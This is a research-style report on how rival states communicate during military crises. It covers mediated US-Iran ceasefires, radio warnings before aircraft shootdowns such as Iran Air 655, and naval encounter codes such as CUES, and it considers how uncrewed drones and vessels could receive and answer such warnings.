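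About four hours after the missile attack, an Iranian air defence crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people aboard. An IRGC commander said the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Leaders could use the Swiss to tell each other that the exchange was over, but the crew needed to identify the aircraft on its radar.

### Notice before the strike on Al Udeid

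On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The next evening Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. Qatar had closed its airspace about an hour earlier, and the Americans had already moved most people and aircraft off the base. Nobody was hurt. Trump publicly thanked Iran for giving "early notice".

The governments disagree about who told whom. Iranian officials told journalists that they had coordinated the attack with Qatar, and other reports said Iran had warned Washington through two diplomatic channels hours ahead. Qatari officials called the attack a surprise, though they would have found it awkward to admit knowing that a neighbour was about to fire at their territory. American commanders had their own intelligence that an attack was coming, so the notice may only have confirmed what they expected.

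Iran could give up surprise because it apparently wanted to be seen retaliating more than it wanted to kill Americans. Israel gave Russia much less notice of its strikes in Syria because it needed to destroy its targets.

### Pakistan's channel in the 2026 war

Oman and Qatar had mediated earlier talks between the United States and Iran, but both came under Iranian fire soon after the war began on 28 February 2026. Pakistan, which borders Iran and has good relations with both governments, took over. Its army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, spoke to Trump on 22 March, and Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif spoke to Iran's president the next day, according to DW. Pakistan confirmed that month that it was relaying messages (Arab News, *Why is Pakistan involved in a US-Iran peace deal?*, 2026).

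*Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the US-Iran deal* (Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement from interviews with officials. Pakistani staff relayed texts over a secure system and could have faced life in prison for a leak. Munir also had a direct line to Trump. TRT World's *With WhatsApp and Signal, Pakistan delivered Iran-US ceasefire through deft backroom dealmaking* reports that Pakistani officials also used ordinary messaging apps.

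Trump had threatened to attack on a much larger scale if Iran did not accept terms by 8 p.m. Washington time on 7 April. That evening Iran attacked Saudi Arabia, and for several hours the talks were "almost dead", a source told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint. Pakistani leaders spent the night on the telephone with Trump, Vice President JD Vance and the envoy Steve Witkoff, and with Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the IRGC commander, Ahmad Vahidi. Unlike the Swiss ambassador in 2020, they spoke directly to a man who commanded Iranian forces.

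Trump announced a two-week ceasefire at 6:18 p.m., and Araghchi confirmed it within an hour, according to Nukta's *Pakistan's diplomacy pulls world back from brink as Trump halts Iran strike*. Dawn's *How we got here* reports that the two sides planned to finalise a memorandum electronically through Pakistan. Both could then commit at the same moment without appearing to negotiate with each other.

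### "Everywhere including Lebanon"

The two sides disagreed almost at once about whether the truce covered Lebanon, where Israel was also fighting Iran's ally Hezbollah. Sharif had announced a ceasefire "everywhere including Lebanon", according to AFP's *Pakistan PM says US-Iran ceasefire covers 'everywhere' including Lebanon* (2026). The next day Vance said the United States had never agreed to include Lebanon and called Iran's belief that it had "a legitimate misunderstanding", according to Pamuk and Jones's *US did not agree that ceasefire would cover Lebanon, Vance says* (2026).

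Pakistan may have overstated what Washington had accepted, or Washington may have changed its position after Israel objected. The public evidence doesn't show which. An intermediary under a deadline has a reason to leave such a point vague, because either side may refuse to sign if it sees exactly what the other means.

The misunderstanding was dangerous. On 7 June Israel struck Beirut, Iran fired missiles at Israel in response, and the United States and Iran resumed strikes on each other. Negotiators eventually added Lebanon to the text, but Iran said the wording required Israel to withdraw from Lebanon, and Israel refused.

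### Mediators who argued with both sides

By mid-May the talks had stalled, and both governments asked Qatar for help. *High-wire diplomacy delivered US-Iran deal but hardest stage lies ahead, sources say* (Sayeed, Mills and colleagues, 2026) describes weeks of late-night calls and competing drafts, with new obstacles every few days.

Intermediaries had to carry some messages by hand. On 7 June, Pakistan's interior minister was in Tehran with a message for the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, who had been in hiding since the start of the war. However fast Pakistan's equipment was, final delivery depended on whoever could reach Khamenei.

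On 11 June, Qatari mediators who had spent the night in talks were stranded on their plane at Tehran's airport while American and Iranian forces exchanged strikes. Trump threatened to hit Iran "VERY HARD" that night. Qatar's emir telephoned him and said a deal was close, and Trump called off the strikes. Three days later Israel hit Beirut again. The Qataris, who had just negotiated in Tehran for 17 hours, persuaded Iranian officials that retaliating would only help the deal's opponents. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June.

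This account comes partly from a diplomat briefed on the talks, and people close to a mediation tend to give the mediation credit. Trump may also have made the threat to speed up the talks. But a mediator who knows the state of the drafts can tell a president something his own intelligence agencies may not, and can argue for waiting.

### The line that the IRGC denied

After talks in Switzerland, the mediators announced on 22 June that the United States and Iran would set up a direct line to prevent incidents in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Stephen N R's *US, Iran establish Hormuz crisis hotline to safeguard shipping*. Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, confirmed that the two countries had agreed on "a center and a communications line", according to *Iran to set up Hormuz hotline with US*, carried by Iran Herald. Vance said that an IRGC officer would sit in Doha with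 an officer from US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East.

Late on 25 June an unidentified projectile hit the container ship Ever Lovely in the strait. Trump said that Iran had launched at least four attack drones at ships, and that one had struck a cargo vessel and American forces had shot down the others. The United States bombed military sites on Iran's coast the next day. The IRGC's spokesman meanwhile called the direct line a "sheer lie", according to Euronews' *IRGC denies direct hotline with US, as Trump warns of ceasefire violations* (2026).

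Iranian state television had reported the opposite (The New Region, *Iranian state TV, IRGC clash over existence of US communication line*, 2026). A day later, a security source said that the line existed but connected officials, not armed forces, which would reconcile the two accounts (Press TV, *Iran-US communication line in Hormuz political, not military; transit rules unchanged*, 2026). Vance told Tehran to "pick up the phone" if it had complaints, according to an Al Jazeera report republished in Dominican Republic Post (*‘Pick up the phone’*, 2026). There is no public sign that anyone used the line before the American strikes.

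American officials once saw no need for such a line. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Crisis Group said that "you don't need a hotline with the IRGC to communicate" because Washington could complain through diplomats. He also pointed out that the IRGC's navy, unlike the regular navy, does not report to the elected government. This separation helps explain why Ghalibaf could agree to a line and the IRGC could deny it four days later. A diplomatic message to Iran's government may not reach the people operating drones and boats in the strait soon enough to affect what they do.

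### More mediators and slower talks

The fighting resumed in July. On 11 July American forces struck Iranian targets hours after regional diplomats finished talks on the strait, and Iran fired at Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, according to Axios' *U.S. and Iran trade strikes after IRGC declares Strait of Hormuz "closed"* (2026). Qatar was carrying messages for Iran when Iran attacked it again.

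Pakistan and Qatar then proposed that both sides return to the positions they held before 9 July. Trump paused the bombing after two weeks of nightly strikes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Mideast diplomacy intensifies after US, Iran halt attacks* reports the proposal and another likely reason for the pause, that American stocks of air defence missiles were running low.

By December several countries had contacts in Tehran.

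| Intermediary | Known Iranian contacts in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | The president, the foreign minister and the IRGC commander |
| Qatar | Ghalibaf, Araghchi and Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council |
| United Arab Emirates | The IRGC commander and his senior officers |
| Egypt | The IRGC commander, through Egypt's intelligence chief |

A government with several messengers has to make sure they all say the same thing. On 3 December Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House for this purpose, Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He also wanted to hear what they knew of discussions inside Iran. The Emiratis had repeatedly proposed direct talks between American officials and the IRGC, but Washington declined.

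Qatar had recently given the United States and Iran a draft interim agreement, according to Xinhua. Under the draft, the United States would lift its naval blockade and release some Iranian money, and Iran would admit nuclear inspectors and reopen the strait under an arrangement with Oman, to which Washington objected.

The Jerusalem Post's *Iran asked UK national security adviser to help reopen US peace talks*, citing the Telegraph, quotes an Iranian source who complained that Arab mediators were good "but they are slow" and wanted somebody who could put pressure on Washington. Britain denied that its adviser was holding such talks. The impasse had already lasted months, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026). A faster mediator would probably not have ended it, because Iran wanted the blockade and sanctions lifted before it would meet,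 and the United States refused to offer anything in exchange for a meeting.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Outsiders played a part in the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, even though the two countries had a direct military line. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and struck sites there on the night of 6–7 May. Both countries then sent large numbers of drones across the frontier, and by the morning of 10 May they were attacking each other's air bases with missiles.

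According to India's foreign ministry, Pakistan's diplomatic mission in Delhi asked at 12:37 p.m. Indian time for a call between the two directors general of military operations. The ministry said that Pakistan had trouble connecting the hotline for technical reasons, and that the officers spoke at 3:35 p.m., when the Indian director was free. They agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. The call came almost three hours after the request and left 85 minutes for orders to reach the forces. Both sides reported violations that night.

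Trump announced the ceasefire before India did and said the United States had mediated it. Vance reportedly helped craft the deal in calls with both prime ministers (Mitra 2025, *Decisions, Hotlines and Mediators*). Pakistan thanked the Americans. India denied any mediation, and in June its foreign secretary said that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had told Trump so directly. India said the two militaries had arranged the ceasefire themselves at Pakistan's request.

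These accounts can be reconciled. American calls may have persuaded Pakistan to ask for the conversation, or assured it that India would stop too, while the two officers settled the time and terms. India has long insisted that its disputes with Pakistan are for the two countries alone, so it had reason to play down outside help, and Trump had reason to exaggerate it. Kempkey and colleagues point out that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. That may make it harder to find an outsider both accept as neutral.

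### What an intermediary can do after a clash between machines

Suppose A and B have no direct channel when their drones shoot each other down over the strait, and a third state, C, carries their messages. Even if C delivered its first message in five minutes, as the Swiss reportedly did in 2020, it would take 75 times as long as the four seconds in which the drones destroyed each other. Most messages would take far longer, because C's diplomats would first have to find the right person.

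C could still be useful before and after the clash. The day before, A could announce its patrol areas through C without recognising B's claim to the strait. Afterwards, C could carry A's promise to keep its remaining drones back, which A could make more easily if nobody saw it talking to B. But B may wonder whether A would keep a promise it could later deny making.

C could also act as a witness. With its own coastal radar, it could tell both governments which drone crossed a boundary first and whether more were coming. If B trusted C, it would have more reason to believe this report than A's own logs. The radar could not show why A's software fired. If C bought its weapons from A, B might dismiss C's evidence, as Washington dismissed Panikkar.

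C would also need to reach whoever sets the drones' firing rules. If a force like the IRGC controls A's drones, a promise from A's foreign minister may not change what they do in the strait that night. C would do better to have the drone commander's phone number before the first shot, as Pakistan had Vahidi's by April 2026.

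## Radio warnings before a shootdown, and whether uncrewed aircraft can answer them

A radio operator on a warship or at a coastal radar station can speak to an approaching aircraft within seconds, without going through either government. The operator uses the emergency frequencies that pilots call "guard", 121.5 MHz for civil aircraft and 243 MHz for military aircraft. The call only helps if someone hears it, recognises which aircraft it is for and can change that aircraft's course in time.

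### The steps before force

*Rules of the Air* (2024), from the United Nations civil aviation agency ICAO, sets out the international part of the procedure. ICAO's binding standards mostly cover what the pilot of an intercepted civil aircraft must do. For the intercepting side, ICAO mainly makes recommendations, and each state writes its own orders. In Britain, a government minister issues them, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11015 Interception*.

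| Step | What happens | Who sets the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Radar crews check the aircraft's transponder signal and ask civil controllers about it | National practice, though ICAO urges close coordination with controllers |
| Radio call | The interceptor or its ground station calls on 121.5 MHz. The intercepted pilot calls on 121.5 and, if that fails, on 243 | ICAO recommendation for the interceptor, ICAO standard for the civil pilot |
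| Visual signals | A fighter ahead and to the left rocks its wings and flashes its lights, meaning "follow me". The other pilot rocks his wings to agree | ICAO standard |
| Escort | The fighter leads the aircraft away or to an airfield | ICAO standard for the signals, national decision on whether to escort |
| Warning shots | A fighter fires tracer rounds or flares where the pilot can see them | National practice. ICAO calls tracer hazardous and expects states to avoid it |
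| Weapons | The interceptor or a ground battery fires at the aircraft | National rules, but states have agreed not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight |

These rules protect civil aircraft. When two military aircraft meet, their crews follow national rules of engagement and any agreement between their governments. States may also add their own steps, such as the show of force that coalition aircraft flew hours before an American fighter shot down a Syrian Su-22 in 2017.

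Automation can already cause confusion during this procedure. Airliners carry a system that detects a possible collision and tells the pilot how to avoid it. ICAO warns that this system may treat an approaching fighter as a collision threat, and that the fighter's pilot may then read the airliner's sudden manoeuvre as hostile. ICAO therefore asks fighter pilots to stop transmitting their altitude within 37 kilometres of the aircraft they are intercepting.

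### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, warned it repeatedly and then shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the warnings from the Vincennes's data tapes, logs and testimony. Its timeline lists five calls from the ship on the military distress frequency, which airline pilots do not normally monitor, and three on the civil one. These are some of the calls, in local time.

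| Time | Frequency | How the caller addressed the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:19 | Military | "Unidentified Iranian aircraft", with course, speed and altitude |
| 10:20 | Civil | "Unknown aircraft", with course, speed and position |
| 10:21 | Military | "Iranian fighter" |
| 10:21 | Civil | "Unidentified aircraft", 30 miles from the ship |
| 10:22 | Military | "Iranian F-14" |
| 10:22 | Civil | "Unknown aircraft", 20 miles from the ship |
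| 10:23 | Civil, from the frigate Sides | Apparently by its transponder code, 6760 |

None of these calls used the flight number. The Vincennes had the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. To know that a call was for them, the pilots had to match it to their own course, speed and position while climbing away from the airport. Even the speed might not have matched, because a ship's radar measures speed over the surface and a pilot's main instrument shows speed through the air. The investigators concluded that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. The Sides used the transponder code, which was easier for the pilots to recognize because they had set it themselves, but it called less than two minutes before the Vincennes fired its missiles.

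The pilots may not have heard any of the calls. The investigators thought the crew were probably not listening on 121.5 MHz, because they were busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. An American notice the year before had told aircraft in the Gulf to monitor that frequency. A British warship roughly 140 kilometres away recorded the warnings, but the Italian navy said its ship in the same area had not heard them. Controllers at Bandar Abbas and in Tehran either did not hear them or did not pass them on.

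Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between detection and impact. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. His superior had told him to warn the aircraft first. Rogers later gave the aircraft's failure to respond as one of his reasons for firing, although the investigators noted that a ship can't know whether an aircraft has heard a challenge unless the aircraft replies or turns away. If a ship's crew treats silence as evidence of hostility, a warning that the aircraft doesn't hear can put it in more danger than no warning would.

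The captain of the nearby Sides correctly decided that the aircraft was an airliner but did not tell the crew of the Vincennes, because he assumed the cruiser's more advanced radar gave them a better picture, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

### The Russian Su-24

On 24 November 2015 a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border. The Turkish Embassy in Washington's *Press Release on Violation of the Turkish Airspace* says that a Turkish radar station warned two aircraft ten times in five minutes on the guard channel, telling them to turn south. By Turkey's account, both then crossed 1.36 miles of Turkish airspace in 17 seconds. One left, and the F-16 fired on the other.

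Ten warnings in five minutes is an average of one every 30 seconds, and the crossing took less time than that. At the speed Turkey's figures imply, the bombers flew about 24 miles during those five minutes. Their crews had time to turn away if they heard the calls, but almost none to explain themselves once they were inside Turkish airspace. Turkey said it had already told Russia how it would treat unidentified aircraft approaching from Syria, so the decision to shoot largely followed a standing rule.

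Russia denied both the warning and the crossing. Its air force commander, Viktor Bondarev, said recordings at Russia's Khmeimim base and aboard the lead aircraft contained no call from the F-16 on a "frequency agreed earlier", according to TASS's *Russia's Aerospace Forces chief*. His statement does not contradict Turkey's account of who called and on which channel. The Aviationist (2015) suggested that Russia might be right that the F-16 did not call, because a ground radar station had given the warnings.

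The surviving Russian airman, Konstantin Murakhtin, told state media that he had received no radio or visual warning, RFE/RL reported. But a US military spokesman in Baghdad, Colonel Steve Warren, said the Americans had heard the exchange on open channels and confirmed ten unanswered warnings, according to Newshub (2015). Turkey therefore very probably sent the warnings. It is still uncertain whether the bomber's crew heard them, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Tensions escalate between Russia and Turkey over downed Russian plane* noted after Turkish recordings appeared with no Russian reply on them.

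### The American RQ-4

Both of those cases involved crewed aircraft. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large remotely piloted surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. In a letter to the United Nations, Iran (2019) said the drone had turned off its identification equipment and entered Iranian airspace despite repeated radio warnings. The Pentagon quoted the regional US air commander as saying the drone had never entered Iranian airspace.

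Iranian general Amir Ali Hajizadeh said Iran warned the drone twice, the second time at 3:55 a.m., and fired at 4:05 after it kept to its course, according to Business Standard's *Iran gave 2 warnings before downing US drone* (2019). Nobody was aboard to hear the warnings, but he said such drones relay the signals they receive to their operators.

US Central Command gave a different account, as Pawlyk (2019) reported in *CENTCOM*. Its analysts found that Iranian air defence stations had called American aircraft on the guard frequency six times in the 12 hours before and after the shootdown. The RQ-4 had recorded none of these calls, and no other American aircraft had picked up a warning at the time of the shot.

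Several crews might have heard a warning. More than a dozen American military aircraft flew near Iran that day, and a crewed P-8 patrol aircraft was close enough to photograph the shootdown, according to Janes. Guard radio travels in nearly straight lines, so higher aircraft can receive it from farther away. At 60,000 feet, which the Global Hawk can reach, an aircraft can in principle receive a ground station about 550 kilometres away. The lack of any American record of a warning is therefore evidence against Iran's account, but that evidence comes entirely from the American side, and Iran may have called on another frequency.

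If Iran did call at 3:55, the remote pilot had ten minutes to act, more than twice as long as Rogers had. The pilot could have turned the drone away or replied that it was in international airspace. Turning away might have looked like accepting Iran's version of the boundary, so the United States had a reason to keep the drone on course even if the pilot heard the warning.

Hajizadeh also said that Iran could have hit the P-8 but shot down the drone instead, which had nobody aboard, to warn American forces. Central Command said there was no military hotline, so Iran could not have sent the warning that way.

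### Interceptions in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent European cases have involved aircraft that probably could not have answered a radio warning. Turkish forces shot down a wayward drone in December 2025 (Yaylali, 2025, *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone*). On 24 July 2026 a Romanian F-16 destroyed a drone that had flown inland from the Black Sea (The News International, 2026, *Romanian F-16 fighter jet shoots down drone over its airspace*). On 15 September an Italian jet on NATO patrol shot down another over Lithuania, and Italy's defence minister said it had most probably come from Russia (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania*).

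It is unclear whether anyone radioed a warning to these drones before firing. Cheap attack drones and decoys usually carry no aviation radio, so warning one would only waste time. A fighter pilot can better use that time to wait until the wreckage will fall somewhere safe. The Romanian pilot fired over an unpopulated area.

An American MQ-9, by contrast, has a remote crew who could answer a warning. Iran's IRGC said in August that it had shot one down above the Strait of Hormuz, according to Sputnik's *IRGC Claims Shot Down US MQ-9 Drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The two countries had been at war that year, and a warning would have given the crew a chance to fly the drone away.

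### From the drone's radio to the remote pilot

If a drone's radio is tuned to the right frequency, its equipment converts a spoken warning to data and sends it by satellite to a ground station and then to the remote pilot's headset. The pilot's reply and any steering command travel back the same way.

A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up and back down. A question and answer therefore take about half a second longer than they would in a cockpit, plus some processing time. This delay is a nuisance in conversation but unimportant compared with Iran's ten minutes. Turning the aircraft takes much longer, about 28 seconds for a right-angle turn at 100 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees.

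Speaking a warning also takes time. The Vincennes's 10:21 warning on the civil frequency was about 50 words long, which takes 20 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. In the disputed strait, the drones of States A and B start five kilometres apart and come within range after 30 seconds. If B began the same warning at once and A's drone turned as soon as the warning ended, the drones would be within range before A's had finished a right-angle turn. A shorter order, such as "turn back now", would leave more time to obey.

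Visual signals are less reliable for a drone. ICAO tells an interceptor to fly where the other pilot can see it. But a drone's cameras may be pointing at the ground, so the remote crew might miss a fighter rocking its wings beside the drone.

A transponder code can help radar crews identify a drone, but not determine its operators' intent. Iran Air 655 sent its civil code throughout the flight, but the Vincennes's crew gave more weight to a military code that probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Iranian military aircraft had also used civil codes, so the airliner's code alone would not have proved that it was civilian.

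### When the link fails

When a drone loses its satellite link, it follows lost-link instructions that its operators stored before the flight. It may continue on its route, circle at a chosen point while it tries to reconnect, or fly home.

Civil aviation solves a similar problem by making an aircraft's behavior predictable when it loses contact. When a crewed aircraft loses its radio in cloud, under radar control, ICAO's rules generally require the pilot to hold the last assigned speed and height for seven minutes and then return to the flight plan, so controllers can keep other aircraft out of the way. An operator who wants to fly a civil drone over another country must request permission at least seven days ahead and describe what the drone will do if its control link fails.

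A military drone off a rival's coast gives no such notice. B's radar crew might see A's drone fail to answer a warning and turn towards them, without knowing that its link had failed and that the shortest way home led past B's coast. A could avoid this by choosing a lost-link route that always leads away from B and telling B about it in advance.

A defender's jamming can also stop a drone from responding to a warning. Pawlyk reports that in July 2019, US Marines aboard the USS Boxer jammed an Iranian drone that had come within 1,000 yards of the ship. If a ship jams a drone's control link before issuing a warning on the guard frequency, the remote pilot may be unable to comply.

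### An aircraft that must understand the order itself

An autonomous drone could work without the satellite link, but its software would have to pick the words out of static and accented speech, decide whether the call was for it, turn the order into a manoeuvre, check that the manoeuvre was safe and then reply.

Software could do some of this better than the crew of Flight 655. It can instantly compare the course and position in a warning with its own, and it can monitor guard for the whole flight without being distracted by take-off. ICAO has also standardised phrases for crews who share no language. The interceptor has five, such as "follow" and "you land", and says each one twice. But none means "turn away", which is what the Vincennes and Turkey wanted the aircraft to do. States would have to add that order if they wanted drones to recognise it reliably.

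The drone should also answer, even if it will not comply. The standard replies include "wilco" (will comply) and "can not". A recorded message that the drone had received the warning and was reporting it to its operators would at least stop B from treating silence as a threat.

The safety check matters because even a genuine order can be dangerous. On 8 June 1988, less than a month before the loss of Flight 655, the US warship Halyburton told a British Airways flight landing at Dubai to turn. The pilot obeyed and almost collided with another civil aircraft. An autonomous drone that put a warship's order ahead of its own collision checks could run the same risk, with no pilot aboard to spot the other aircraft.

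### Steering a drone with false warnings

Anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast on the guard frequency. If A's drones obeyed every warning, B could send false ones to drive them out of the strait, to lure them into its own airspace and shoot them down as intruders, or to make them land so that it could seize them. Forged radio calls can deceive human pilots too, but a pilot may notice that an order makes no sense, and the same trick is less likely to work on a whole fleet of crewed aircraft.

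A could limit the damage by programming its drones to accept only orders that take them away from B, along routes that A has already checked. The drones would reject any order to land, descend or cross the boundary, and would report every warning to a person who could send them back to their patrol. A would then lose some patrol time to a false warning, but not a drone. If B sent false warnings every hour, however, A would probably program its drones to stop obeying warnings, and they would then ignore a genuine one as well.

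## Rules for encounters at sea when a vessel has no crew

Ships approach each other much more slowly than aircraft, so their crews usually have minutes to signal and turn. Since 1972, rival navies have agreed on rules for using that time. The rules depend on each bridge having a captain who can read a signal, judge a distance and answer for a mistake, and an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to do this.

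### The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval staffs then negotiated an agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion and a lack of political attention. The two navies' leaders signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

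The international collision regulations already determine which ship gives way, and the agreement adds duties for warships and military aircraft. Ships must stay out of the other navy's formations, and a ship shadowing another must keep far enough away not to endanger or hinder it. Captains use the international signal code and some special signals the two navies devised to show what they are about to do. They may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and pilots may not make mock attacks or perform aerobatics over them. The agreement sets no minimum distance, so each captain must judge what is safe.

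After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés, and officers from both sides meet each year to review what happened. This process is too slow to stop a collision, but it lets a navy correct a captain before the next encounter. Engineers could correct a whole fleet of uncrewed vessels at once by changing its software, but a bad change would also affect the whole fleet.

### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

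A second US–Soviet agreement, signed in June 1989, covers forces on land, at sea and in the air in peacetime. The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990) deals with four dangers: accidental entry into the other side's territory, harmful use of lasers, harassment in areas where both sides have agreed to take special care, and interference with command networks. A crew that strays across a border must keep trying to make radio contact, and the other side's forces then give it instructions. Ships call each other on 156.8 MHz, and aircrews who see each other monitor the guard frequencies.

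The provision on interference would be useful for uncrewed vessels, which depend on their control links. A crew that detects dangerous interference and suspects the other side's forces may tell them, and those forces must quickly stop the interference if they find they are causing it.

The provision on borders is harder to apply. It covers entry caused by circumstances beyond anyone's control or by unintentional actions of personnel. It is debatable whether either description fits a crossing that happens because a vessel's software misjudged its position.

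### The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea

In December 2013 a Chinese warship cut in front of the cruiser USS Cowpens with 100 yards to spare, according to US officials quoted in Stars and Stripes' *Agreement signed on guidelines for unplanned maritime encounters* (2014). On 22 April 2014, the 21 members of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regional forum of navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in the Chinese port of Qingdao. They had been discussing it since 2000, and China alone had rejected it in 2012, according to *Managing unplanned encounters at sea* (Le Mière, 2014).

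The code is voluntary, and the symposium does not settle disputes about it. A Japanese blog post, *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), reproduces the English text of the 2014 version. That version, like the 1972 agreement, sets no minimum distance. Commanders are to weigh visibility, traffic, weather, nearby hazards, both ships' manoeuvrability, engine reliability and crew training, and how well they understand the other ship's intentions. A prudent commander avoids aiming weapons or fire control radars at the other ship, firing rockets towards it, shining lights onto its bridge or using lasers that could injure its crew.

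Radio is the preferred way to communicate, in English unless the crews agree otherwise. A ship calls on VHF channel 16 (156.8 MHz), and the two ships then agree on a working channel. A caller who doesn't know the other ship's name addresses it as "unknown station" and gives its position, course and speed. The calls that Iran Air 655 did not answer were much like this, but ships usually have longer than aircraft to work out who is calling whom.

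Crews can also use a table of short signals in which a group of letters and numbers stands for a set phrase. Adding "T2145" means the action will start at 21:45 Universal Time, and "2145T" means it will be finished by then. The draft also included green, yellow and red flares for different situations, according to gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*.

One of the code's three important gaps is that it covers navies but not coast guards, which do much of the patrolling in disputed waters. In September 2026 the Lowy Institute's *DIPLOMEX* proposed an exercise to rehearse words that coast guard crews could use to defuse a stand-off.

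The second gap concerns territorial seas, as Le Mière describes the code as applying beyond them. A Pentagon spokesman said it applied regardless of territorial claims, but analysts told MarineLink that China was ambiguous about which waters around the South China Sea's islands and reefs it claimed as territorial. Two captains could therefore disagree about whether the code applied.

The third gap is that the 2014 code does not clearly cover vessels without crews. Its definition of naval aircraft includes uncrewed ones, but its definition of naval ships mentions only warships, submarines and naval auxiliaries, which are other vessels that armed forces own or control. An uncrewed boat could count as an auxiliary if it is a vessel, but legal scholars disagree about whether it is, according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. The Australian Naval Institute reported that the symposium's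 members adopted an updated code in April 2024 and discussed forming a research group on uncrewed systems.

The United States and China also have their own nonbinding memorandum, agreed in November 2014, with rules for encounters between ships. They added rules for encounters in the air in September 2015. Under the air rules, crews should avoid uncivil language and unfriendly gestures.

### Whether the codes reduce incidents

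Admiral Michelle Howard, then the US Navy's second most senior officer, called the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) a success in 2015. According to the Pentagon, she said that the USS Fort Worth had used it in an encounter with a Chinese warship in the South China Sea and that both crews had behaved professionally. The two navies had agreed beforehand to use the code if their ships met. The encounter shows that crews can follow the code, but it doesn't show that the code prevented an accident.

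Dangerous encounters have continued under both arrangements. IMOA's *The Limits of Pacific Maritime Law* noted sarcastically how little the 1972 agreement restrained Russia in April 2014, when a Russian jet repeatedly flew low past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Black Sea. By the American account, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur near a disputed reef in September 2018, four years after China adopted CUES. That was less than half the distance in the Cowpens incident.

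A few dramatic cases don't prove that the codes fail, because navies rarely publicise encounters that go smoothly. A rise in incidents could also mean that ships meet more often. The number of incidents per hundred encounters would be a better measure, but outsiders don't have the figures to calculate it.

The codes probably help most when both captains want to avoid an accident and might misunderstand each other. They help much less when a captain has orders to drive the other ship away, because that captain is coming dangerously close on purpose. American officers had a similar problem over Syria, where the Russians understood their warnings but still bombed.

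### The seizure of an American glider in 2016

On 15 December 2016 the USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. A glider is a small uncrewed vehicle that moves slowly through the sea and measures conditions such as temperature and salinity. A Chinese navy ship lowered a boat, and its crew took one of the gliders.

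The Bowditch radioed the Chinese ship and asked for the glider back. The Chinese crew acknowledged the calls, then ignored them and sailed away with the glider. According to Freeman and McFarland, the two governments seem not to have used the Defense telephone link. After diplomatic contacts, China returned the glider to an American destroyer on 20 December, near where the Chinese ship had taken it.

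The Chinese crew received the request within minutes, so a radio failure did not cause the five-day wait. The crew may have lacked the authority to return the glider, or had orders to keep it. China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. The Pentagon replied that the glider was a US vessel with sovereign immunity, which would mean no other state could lawfully seize it.

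China could not have given the same explanation for seizing a boat with sailors aboard. A crew can say whose vessel it is and refuse to leave, and boarding by force could harm them, which makes seizure far riskier. The U.S. Naval Institute published an argument that remotely piloted surface vessels do not meet the collision regulations and that China and Iran use this to justify seizures. In 2022 Iranian forces seized American sail-powered drones in the Gulf and the Red Sea, called them a danger to shipping and later released them.

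The lack of a crew also made the dispute easier to settle. Nobody was hurt or held prisoner, so the governments could spend several days arranging the glider's return without much danger of a clash.

### A destroyer signals an uncrewed vessel

Suppose a destroyer from State B meets an uncrewed patrol vessel from State A in the disputed strait. They are six nautical miles apart and heading straight for each other, both at 20 knots, so they would meet in nine minutes. The destroyer has to hold its course because a helicopter is about to land on it. Its captain calls the vessel on channel 16 and also sends the letter D by lamp and flag. In the international signal code, D means "keep clear of me; I am manoeuvring with difficulty".

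| Signal | What the vessel needs to receive it | Who or what can interpret it | How the vessel can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | A radio tuned to channel 16 | The remote operator, or speech recognition software | The operator speaks through the vessel's radio, or software plays a recorded reply |
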